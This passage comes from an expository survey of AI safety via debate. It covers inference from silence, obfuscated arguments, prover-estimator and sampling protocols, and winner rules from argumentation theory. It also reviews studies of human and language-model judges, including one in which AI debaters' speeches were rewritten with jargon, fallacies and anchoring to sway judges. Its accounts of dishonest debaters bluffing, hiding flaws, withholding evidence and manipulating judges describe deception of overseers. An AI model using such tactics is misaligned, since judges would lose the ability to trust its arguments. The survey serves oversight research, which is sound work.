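Silence is evidence against an argument only if the silent debater also had a reason to make it. In the Bali debate, an opponent who fails to attack C loses, so the opponent's silence about the expedited service is evidence against D. But a proponent who has answered B with C has no reason to mention emergency passports, so the proponent's silence about them is not evidence against E.

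Paul Christiano's version of the inference depends on how many rounds of the debate are left. If none are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters said. If N + 1 rounds are left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge presumes that its author could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. If someone does challenge it, the debaters spend the remaining rounds on that dispute.

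The list of eight numbers shows why the remaining depth matters. The judge can add only one pair of numbers, and two further splits can reduce a dispute about the total to one pair. A debater who gives a false total therefore risks being caught if there is time for both splits. If there is time for only one, the dispute ends with subtotals of four numbers each, which the judge can't check. The opponent then gains little by objecting, so silence is weak evidence that the total is right.

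Christiano acknowledges that even with well-trained debaters, the judge can draw only a weaker conclusion, that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging the other. Two incompatible answers can both go unchallenged because the debaters don't expect to resolve the dispute in the time left. It is an open research question how much the judge can infer when a statement is defensible for N rounds. The hope is that the judge can draw stronger conclusions as N grows.

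One suggestion is to end the debate at random, so that debaters can't save an indefensible statement for the last turn. If the debate has a 10 percent chance of stopping after each statement, every statement has a 90 percent chance of facing a reply. Debaters also can't plan around the turn at which a cycle will be cut off, because they don't know when that will be. However, chance then decides who wins a debate that cycles.

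### Flaws that neither side can find

The inference from silence fails if the opponent knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes ran into this in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. The dishonest side argued that it does, using Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure. The honest side knew that such a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but couldn't say where the argument went wrong.

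An *obfuscated argument* has many steps and only a few flaws, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

A simple example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater shows that it has smaller factors by applying a test for primes and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake. Here the judge might see that checking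 the proof is much easier than factoring the number, but the physics arguments had no such obvious difference.

There is a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. To defend them, the debater chooses two more such statements, B and C, and asserts:

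1. If B, then A.
2. If "if B, then A", then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F".

The first two together imply A, and the last two together imply "if A, then F". Again exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of them false. An opponent who can only guess which branch to follow has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. If we put s = 1/1,024 into the formula for silence, a 50 percent chance that the argument is flawed barely changes.

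The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones. *Debate update* presents two honest arguments about physics. Each already had about 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half the tree. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. Judges often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about these claims to favour the honest side, which is a lot to ask.

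The debaters could argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. But an expert who has solved many similar problems may be suspicious of it only because the approach feels messy. That may be a good reason, but it is hard to break into steps that a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. So the argument must be fairly short, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power reduces the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast randomised procedure can check. For those problems, the debaters could write out the whole proof and an automated checker could check it without any debate.

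### Making the prover find the error

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, has to say which of the probabilities given by the estimator, Bob, is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins, whereas under the 2019 rules Alice's argument would stand.

For example, when Alice defends F by asserting A and "if A, then F", Bob can give each claim a probability of one half. One of the two claims is true, so one of these probabilities is too low, but Alice can't tell which because of the same obfuscation that prevented Bob from finding the false claim.

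Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than Alice does. To find them, Bob repeatedly plays Alice's strategy against itself, so the proof works only for a strategy Alice has fixed in advance. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may accept a false answer to some of them.

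An honest Alice can always win if she can answer the subclaims and her argument is stable, which here means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has written some code and Bob reviews it. She should offer enough tests to show that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each test a little. If every argument for a true claim is fragile, the protocol rejects the claim because it can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones.

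An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her computation or points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the location takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

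The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to evaluate the transcript, and Bob points to a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for every problem in PSPACE, the judge only needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The result also covers PSPACE/poly, where the solver gets advice that depends only on the question's length.

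This is an extreme form of inference from silence. The judge checks one gate and trusts the other million because Bob did not point to them. Bob can check every gate in a circuit of that size, so the judge's trust is reasonable. But the result for PSPACE assumes all-powerful debaters, who by definition can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Someone also has to write the long transcript, even though the judge reads almost none of it.

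### Sampling instead of searching

Li and colleagues propose a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. The debaters combine these answers using a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote. Bob then checks whether small errors could change the result. If the result is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a human judges the last subclaim directly.

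For example, Alice might say that a modelling assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If fewer than half of the 99 papers are correct and support it, at least 17 of her 66 examples must be false, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one at random. If she had claimed only 50 papers, her answer could be wrong with just one false example, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as one in 50.

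The measure behind this is *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. We give each subclaim a nonnegative weight, so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her false answers form one of these sets, because correcting them would change the result. So Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. In the 66-paper example, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.

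Requiring every subclaim to be true is far more sensitive, because one false subclaim out of 99 is enough to change the verdict, and ρ is 99. The labelling procedure has the same weakness. If a root claim survives 99 objections, one mistaken label is enough to change the verdict. This protocol therefore suits arguments that rest on the weight of evidence better than arguments that have to survive every objection.

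Even with a low ρ, catching Alice can take many repetitions when a debate has several rounds, because Bob has to pick a false answer every time. With d rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching her is only 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1 in 1,024, so a 99 percent chance of catching her at least once requires about 4,700 repetitions. Checking the whole tree, with 99 subclaims at each split, would mean judging about 9.5 billion final claims.

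With enough repetitions, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob almost certainly catches a false answer whatever Alice does. This holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect having dominant strategies to make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

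The theory treats human judgments as correct by definition, an assumption that matters a great deal over so many repetitions. If a real judge were wrong 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates. A perfect judge might catch a dishonest Alice with well-hidden errors only four or five times, so with the real judge she would be hard to tell apart from an honest one.

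Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if asking questions is the only way to get information about human judgment. In the same example, Bob and the judge together would have to ask at least 1,004 questions to be right 99 percent of the time. This is consistent with the result about reading 23 bits, because there Bob already knows where the error is, while here he can't predict what a human would decide without asking. A protocol might need fewer questions if it used knowledge of how people reach their judgments, but Li and colleagues doubt that the standard mathematical methods for doing this would work, because they would require something like reading the code of human judgment.

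## How debaters can exploit a winner rule

A semantics that gives the right verdict on every graph can still be a bad winner rule, because the debaters decide what goes into the graph and will add, delay or withhold arguments to win. Under stable semantics, for instance, a losing debater can void the debate by adding an unrelated cycle of attacks. The last-unrefuted rule and grounded semantics avoid that problem but have others.

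### Bluffing on the last turn

If the debaters know when the debate will end, the last speaker can win with a bluff, as Alice could in the vacation debate. The second-to-last speaker knows that a bluff will follow whatever they say, so they gain no more from a good argument than from a bad one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Unless the judge can check the final claim, neither debater has any reason to argue well.

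A random ending reduces the value of a bluff, by an amount we can calculate. Suppose the debate ends with probability p after each statement, and a debater with no honest reply left can still make k bluffs. The opponent refutes each bluff if the debate lasts long enough. The bluffer then has the last word with probability

(1 − (1 − p)²ᵏ) / (2 − p).

If p is 0.1, a debater with one bluff wins 10 percent of the time, and a debater with three wins 25 percent. A debater who never runs out of bluffs wins 53 percent of the time, because the two sides take turns and the bluffer speaks first. Reducing p to 0.01 lowers the chance of winning with three bluffs to 3 percent, but it lengthens the average debate to 100 statements, and a debater with endless bluffs still wins about half the time.

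Even a bluff that rarely works is still better than conceding.

### Making bluffs costly

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a way to make conceding worthwhile in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The judge scores every statement as the debate goes along:

- The judge asks whether the new statement would refute the previous one if nobody answered it.
- If it would, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2.
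- A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn.
- The points add up until the debate ends at random or nobody has more to say.

In Demski's example, a user finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the user may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second concedes. Both AIs score −1, although the kitten is the only suggestion without an unanswered objection. The scores can serve as training rewards, but they don't by themselves determine the winner.

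To see why the penalty is 2 points, take a debater whose argument the opponent has just refuted and who has no honest answer. Conceding adds nothing to the total. A convincing lie adds 1 point at once, but if the debate continues, the opponent refutes it and the liar loses L points. Ignoring any later exchanges, the expected gain from lying is

1 − (1 − p)L.

With a penalty of 1, this equals p, so a debater gains by lying if there is any chance that the debate will end immediately. With a penalty of 2, it equals 2p − 1, so conceding is better for any p below one half. If p is 0.1, for example, lying loses 0.8 points on average.

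But the opponent may fail to refute the lie. If p is 0.1, the penalty of 2 deters lying only if the opponent refutes the lie more than about 56 percent of the time. A false argument whose flaw neither debater can find would escape the penalty.

The penalty can also deter honest debaters. Someone who refutes a lie gains 1 point but loses 2 if the liar responds with another convincing lie. If that is likely enough, saying nothing is safer. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion below the post that the first debater could lie and the second could concede to avoid the penalty.

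Demski also quotes an argument by Vojtech Kovarik that debate has to be zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but would also create a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. If confusion leads to a draw, the debater will speak up. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better to keep quiet. Demski's rules don't penalise confusion, but every successful refutation lowers the two debaters' combined score by 1, so together they do best by leaving each other's claims alone. Demski compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can make a small gain by causing the other a larger loss. One possible answer is to train each statement only on the judge's reaction to it and to the next statement, which gives the debaters less reason to cooperate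 over the long term.

Shah's main objection is that the problem this scoring addresses arises only when debate already fails to favor honesty. If some honest arguments have no convincing refutation, an honest debater gets the last word in a long enough debate, even under ordinary zero-sum scoring. If every argument, true or false, has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from lying, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only stable strategy.

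Demski accepted this and added a note conceding that the post gives little reason to prefer scoring that isn't zero-sum. The remaining hope is that convincing lies, even if they always exist, are harder to find during training than honest refutations. Demski's scoring may still have the advantage of letting developers penalise lying, if they can detect it inside a model. In an ordinary debate, one side often has to defend a worse answer, and penalising lies would make that side's job impossible. Under Demski's rules both debaters can be honest, as long as the second may concede without first offering a different answer.

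### Steering the debate to a side issue

A debater can steer the discussion toward points they are likely to win instead of bluffing. In the early free-text debates, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often moved the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Honest debaters also seemed to do worse when they could only attack a compelling false argument and not present their own case. This is one reason the 2019 rules make both sides build an argument at the same time.

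Under those rules, a debater who can choose which objection to debate next can still steer the debate. Suppose the root claim is that the traveller should go to Bali, and the opponent raises two objections: a true one, that the passport will arrive too late, and a false one, that rain will ruin the trip. The rules as written let the proponent concede the point about the passport and challenge the one about rain. The next round is then about rain, and by winning it the proponent wins the whole debate, even though the traveller can't board the flight.

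Grounded semantics would pick the right winner here if the judge applied it to everything the debaters said, because nothing attacks the objection about the passport. Under the 2019 rules, the opponent does best not to mention the rain. Suppose an opponent has three objections that would win a round with probabilities 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and the proponent chooses which to debate. If the opponent raises all three, the proponent will choose the weakest, leaving the opponent a 60 percent chance of winning. Raising only the strongest gives the opponent a 95 percent chance, so the rule discourages debaters from being thorough.

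### Hiding arguments from grounded semantics

Judging the whole graph stops a debater from winning on a side issue, but it can give debaters a reason to keep arguments out of the graph. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) studies this problem using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that still work when everyone acts in their own interest. In its model, each agent privately holds a set of arguments. The agents simultaneously reveal some or all of their arguments, and the judge computes the grounded extension of everything revealed. Agents can hide arguments but can't make them up, because an outside verifier would catch any fabricated ones. Each wants the judge to accept as many of its own arguments as possible.

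In their example, agent x holds arguments a₁, a₄ and a₅, agent y holds a₂, and agent z holds a₃. Argument a₁ attacks a₂, a₂ attacks a₃, and a₃ attacks both a₄ and a₅.

| What x reveals | Accepted arguments | x's score |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₄, a₅ | a₁, a₃ | 1 |
| a₄, a₅ | a₂, a₄, a₅ | 2 |

By hiding a₁, agent x saves a₂, which defeats the argument that threatened a₄ and a₅.

Debaters usually care about one claim, not about how many of their arguments survive. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, therefore give each agent a *focal argument*, the only one whose acceptance matters to it. Their simplest example is a chain of four arguments, which we can turn into another debate about Bali:

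- The proponent says that the traveller should go.
- The opponent objects that the passport will arrive too late.
- A travel agent replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.
- The proponent privately knows that the passport office has suspended the expedited service.

If everyone reveals everything, the suspension defeats the travel agent's point, so the passport will be late and the proponent loses. The proponent wins by keeping quiet about the suspension.

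A rule is *strategy-proof* if revealing everything is at least as good for each agent as any other choice, whatever the others do. One argument *indirectly defeats* another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. Rahwan and Larson prove that grounded semantics is strategy-proof if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. With focal arguments, it is enough that no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument. The suspension breaks this condition, because a chain of three attacks leads from it to the claim that the traveller should go.

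Rahwan and Larson also state the converse, that whenever the rule is strategy-proof, no agent holds such a pair. But their proof relies on the single example above, and a graph from the later paper is a counterexample. Suppose the proponent also knows that the passport office issues emergency passports on the spot, which refutes the claim that the passport will be late. The judge now accepts all three of the proponent's arguments whatever anyone else reveals. The proponent therefore gains nothing by hiding the suspension, although it still indirectly defeats the root claim.

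Rahwan and colleagues also let agents invent arguments as well as hide them. To guarantee honesty, they add a second condition, that no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends that agent's focal argument. Real debates will seldom meet this condition. For example, a proponent who had never heard of an expedited service would gain by making one up, so someone still has to check the facts under grounded semantics.

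*Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* (Pan, Larson and Rahwan) extends the question to preferred semantics, where the judge may also have to deal with several extensions. *Pareto Optimality in Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) instead compares semantics by how well their outcomes suit agents with various preferences. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This criterion can't help a judge choose a rule for a zero-sum debate, because one side's gain is always the other's loss, so every outcome is Pareto optimal.

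Hiding an argument works only if nobody else reveals it. In the Bali example, an opponent who knew about the suspension would mention it. AI debaters are often copies of the same model, and Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination design relies on each copy knowing what the other knows. Withheld evidence should therefore be less of a problem between copies than between human witnesses, provided the opponent thinks to look for it.

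### Designing the rule from scratch

Heckett and Conitzer also assume that debaters can make only true statements, but they start with a set of possible situations instead of an attack graph. The judge knows which situations are possible and how likely each is, but not which one is real. The real situation determines what each debater can say. The judge publicly commits to a rule that gives each side's probability of winning for every pair of statements, and then the debaters make one statement each at the same time. The rule's error is the expected loss from picking the wrong winner. If the judge only wants to tell which side has the better case, the error is the probability that the wrong side wins.

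The running example is a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone along with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases, but the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can easily find four that support their side, so the examples seem to prove nothing.

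The politician can still learn from how much choice each economist had, for instance by favouring examples from countries with seven-letter names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify than the economist with 8. The first can choose from 35,960 sets of four cases, and the second from only 70.

If the economists don't know each other's options, the judge can put all the possible answers in a random order, announce it, and let the higher-ranked answer win. Each economist then simply gives their highest-ranked set. If the right side has m possible answers and the wrong side has n, the wrong side holds the top one with probability n/(m + n). Asking for several examples at once magnifies the advantage of having more:

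| Examples from each side | Possible answers, right side | Possible answers, wrong side | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.2% |

If the economists know each other's options, the judge can do better. The judge highlights each possible answer with a probability of about 0.45 percent, and a highlighted answer beats one that isn't. A coin toss decides in advance which answer wins in each pair of highlighted answers. On average the right side has 162 highlighted answers and the wrong side has 0.3. Even when the wrong side has one or two, the right side can almost always find an answer that beats every one of them. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99 percent of the time.

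When the debaters know each other's options, the smallest achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in m/n. When they don't, the random order guarantees an error of at most n/(m + n). No general method can do much better in that case, because for some problems every rule has an error of at least n/(2m).

When debaters have private information, having more to say can also hurt the side that should win. Suppose the debate is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the wrong side can make only one of the three moves. If the right side can make only the move that beats that one, the usual rules of the game always pick the right winner. But if the right side can make any move, it no longer knows which move the other side has, and every rule has an error of at least one in six.

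Finding a perfect rule, one under which the right side always wins, can be very hard. A computer can quickly calculate a given rule's error, but deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The proof turns such a formula into a debate. In some situations the first debater should win and can say only that a certain variable is true or that it is false. In others the second debater should win and has to point to a variable that satisfies a certain clause. A perfect rule exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

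Deciding some debates by coin flip can also reduce a rule's error. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a rule that leaves some pairs of answers to chance has an error of 5 percent, while every rule that always names a definite winner has an error of at least 5.6 percent. Chance can help because debaters choose what to say after seeing the rule, and they can exploit a predictable one. When the evidence is already fixed, a coin flip never beats the better of two fixed verdicts.

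In an attack graph, the courier's claim of two weeks conflicts with the passport office's claim of eight weeks because of what the claims mean. But in the minimum wage example, the judge decides at random which answer beats which. The rule measures how many true statements each side could have made, so it works only if the side with more of them is usually right. It would be a poor way to decide about Bali, where one fact about the passport can outweigh any number of facts about beaches.

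The method also needs a judge who can check each example and a practical way to announce the rule. The politician's rule, written out in full, would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Debates with several rounds fit the framework in principle if we treat each debater's complete plan as a single statement, but the judge sees only the moves the debaters actually make, so the judge can't reward every difference between plans. If an economist could split one wage increase into several examples by counting each region separately, the rule would reward whoever was better at splitting.

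## Tests with people and language models

Grounded semantics marks a claim "in" whether nobody attacked it or someone attacked it and lost. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies of how people judge the second kind of claim, whose attacker has been refuted. People accepted the restored claim, as all the standard semantics predict, but with less confidence than they had in a claim without attackers.

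People may feel that a claim is safer if nobody has attacked it. They may also have read the examples differently from the experimenters, for instance by doubting that the last argument refuted the one before. Either way, the result describes what people accept, so it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute over whether they should accept reinstated claims.

The lost confidence makes no difference if the judge only names a winner. But if the reward depends on the judge's confidence, an opponent could gain by raising an objection that the proponent is sure to refute.

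### Which semantics people follow

Rahwan and colleagues also tested a graph with the same shape as the home-delivery debate, where two rival arguments attack a third, which attacks a fourth. Preferred semantics predicted people's judgments better than grounded semantics did. In 2018 Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume tested both graphs again and added one with five arguments, three of them in a cycle. CF2, stage and stage2 semantics, which can accept one member of such a cycle, predicted people's answers better than preferred and semi-stable semantics, which can't.

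These graphs were too few and too simple to distinguish all the semantics, so *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used twelve graphs with three to eight arguments each. The 61 undergraduates who took part imagined looking for buried treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. One islander might say that Hans is untrustworthy and that there is treasure by the well. This argument attacks whatever Hans says. The students saw the arguments in words and as a graph, and marked each one "accept", "reject" or "undecided". They answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then gave a final answer alone.

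For each semantics, the prediction was "accept" if every extension contains the argument, "reject" if every extension attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise. The table shows how often the final answers matched these predictions. The middle column covers students who mostly followed rules that all six semantics share, such as rejecting an argument after accepting its attacker. The last column covers the students in that group who gave at least one answer that fits these rules but differs from the grounded prediction.

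| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 consistent students | 27 who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Stage2 | 68.4% | 74.2% | 74.9% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.1% | 67.0% |

Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would agree with it 80 percent of the time. Its high score may therefore reflect students' caution more than their reasoning about the graph. Its score in the last column is lower partly because that column includes only students who departed from it. CF2's lead over preferred and stage2 semantics in that column is more informative.

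CF2 did worse than some of its rivals on only one graph, which contained a cycle of six claims. In such a cycle, CF2 accepts strange combinations, such as the first and fourth claims alone. *SCF2* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2019) proposed a new semantics motivated by two new formal principles and supported by these findings.

The results are a problem for anyone who wants a debate rule to both match human judgment and require an answer to every attack, because CF2 doesn't require one. But the treasure story has no correct answers, so the study can't show that people who follow CF2 reach the truth more often. Cramer and Guillaume also point out that when arguments are structured, CF2 can accept some statements without accepting what strictly follows from them.

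The students could see the graph, but a judge reading a transcript cannot. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, 96 people judged arguments either from the text alone or from the text and a drawing of the graph. The drawing brought their judgments closer to the principles of *graded semantics*, which give arguments scores instead of labels. One of these principles ranks an unattacked argument above an attacked one, which fits the loss of confidence in reinstated claims.

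### Predicting a jury's decision

*Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes, 2023) used 29 Catalan-language debates from a university tournament for a test against known winners. A jury had scored each debate, and annotators had marked which statements supported, restated or contradicted each other. The researchers merged statements linked by support or restatement into one argument and treated contradictions as attacks.

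The researchers predicted the winner from semantics alone by computing the extensions and choosing the side with more accepted arguments. They also tried a language model on the transcripts, a neural network on the annotated graphs, and a combination in which the network learned from the text of the accepted arguments. The F1 score combines two measures of accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
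|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.55 |
| Naive semantics alone | 0.48 |
| Preferred semantics alone | 0.53 |
| Language model on the transcript | 0.33 |
| Network on the annotated graph | 0.33 |
| Naive semantics and network | 0.64 |
| Preferred semantics and network | 0.52 |

Semantics alone did no better than chance, but the test applied it oddly, by counting each side's accepted arguments. In the seven-argument Bali tree, the proponent has three accepted arguments and the opponent has one. The opponent could win this count by adding three irrelevant, unattacked remarks, even though the root claim would still be accepted. The jury also judged the quality of the argumentation, which an attack graph mostly leaves out.

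The combined method's success is weak evidence for naive semantics as a rule for deciding winners. Naive semantics produced 471 extensions from the 29 debates, while preferred semantics produced only 32, so the network had far more examples to learn from with naive semantics. Each run tested only six debates, so all these scores are unreliable. The language model was an older one with little training data, and it predicted a win for the side in favour every time.

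A more recent study has a larger sample but predicts persuasion instead of a jury's decision. Pireaud, David and colleagues, in *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, used 600 debates in which each participant was a person or GPT-4. They fitted the parameters of a graded semantics to predict whether a participant would move between opposing, neutral and supporting positions. The best of several hundred configurations was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for always predicting the most common outcome and 64.4 percent for the best language model. With so many configurations, luck may explain part of the margin. A debater who persuades someone of a falsehood also counts as successful in this study.

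Only 7 of the 600 graphs contained a cycle. On the other 593, Dung's four semantics would give the same result if applied to the attacks. Cycles may be rare partly because each statement in the transcript is a separate node, even if it repeats an earlier one.

### Language models and attack graphs

Computing an extension used to be hard for language models. *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 2,000 random graphs with 6 to 25 arguments. GPT-4o, prompted to work step by step, found the exact grounded extension 54 percent of the time. Two smaller models trained on worked solutions reached 91 and 95 percent. Typical mistakes were adding attacks that weren't in the graph, forgetting a label and stopping too soon.

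These scores are two years old, and current models seem to have no published results on the same benchmark. The lack of newer results hardly matters for a debate judge, because the harder task is turning a transcript into an argument graph. Once the graph exists, a short program can compute the grounded extension without mistakes.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models to rank the arguments in a debate without showing them the graph. They compared the rankings with those from QuAD, a graded semantics in which supporters raise an argument's score and attackers lower it, by an amount that depends on their own scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. On 19 short debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. On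 the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best average was 0.35, and the models did worse on the two longer acts. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old.

A low correlation doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. Every argument had the same initial weight, so a model could lower its correlation by ranking a silly argument low because of its content.

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 300 machine-generated debates. Six models first read each whole debate and ranked its arguments. They then rated how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and a formula turned these ratings into a ranking. Pairs of models agreed on which of two arguments ranked higher about 67 percent of the time with the first method and 81 percent with the second. Explaining to the models what makes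 an argument well defended, without using the formula, raised agreement slightly in one type of debate and lowered it sharply in the other.

The formula gives an argument x the strength

s(x) = (1 + 0.6 D(x)) / (1 + A(x)).

A(x) is the total strength of x's attackers, weighted by how strongly they attack it. D(x) is the corresponding total for arguments that attack those attackers. Suppose C attacks B and B attacks the root claim R, both with full weight. C has strength 1, B has strength 1/2, and R has strength 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. R would have strength 1 without the attack, so a refuted objection leaves it stronger than before. Rahwan and colleagues found the opposite in people. This effect would also give a proponent a reason to welcome bad objections.

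Misra and colleagues measured agreement rather than correctness, and a formula that ranked the arguments alphabetically would produce perfect agreement. Their scores also don't track how convincing people find the arguments, which the paper presents as a sign that the formula measures something else.

Some systems apply grounded semantics itself to graphs that language models produce, but for tasks other than judging AI debates. Han and colleagues use it for fact-checking. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which models with different perspectives, such as finance and risk management, propose interpretations of past events and attack each other's proposals. In one of its four example queries, all the proposals attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty and the system reports the disagreement. Four examples are too few to show how often the system's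 graphs are right, and the paper leaves open whether models reliably attack only when they have a good reason.

### How debaters can sway a judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., October 2026) tested whether rhetoric can change who wins. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect in a detective story with a known culprit. The researchers made 68 debates from four stories and rewrote one side's speeches in most of them to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to stick with the first information they hear. Then 369 people each read one debate and chose a culprit.

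The rewriting moved judgments toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. But they also wrote the instructions for these techniques themselves, and a debater trained to win might find more effective ones.

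People chose the true culprit 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The second side also had the final rebuttal, so having the last word didn't seem to help. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

Carro and colleagues studied the effect of judges' prior beliefs. Their debates were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. Combining several people's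 judgments in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement.

Model judges gave mixed results. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, though the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was right only 13 percent of the time before the debates and 8 percent after them. On average, the debates helped people correct a mistaken view, but not this model.

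### Would a fixed rule remove these errors?

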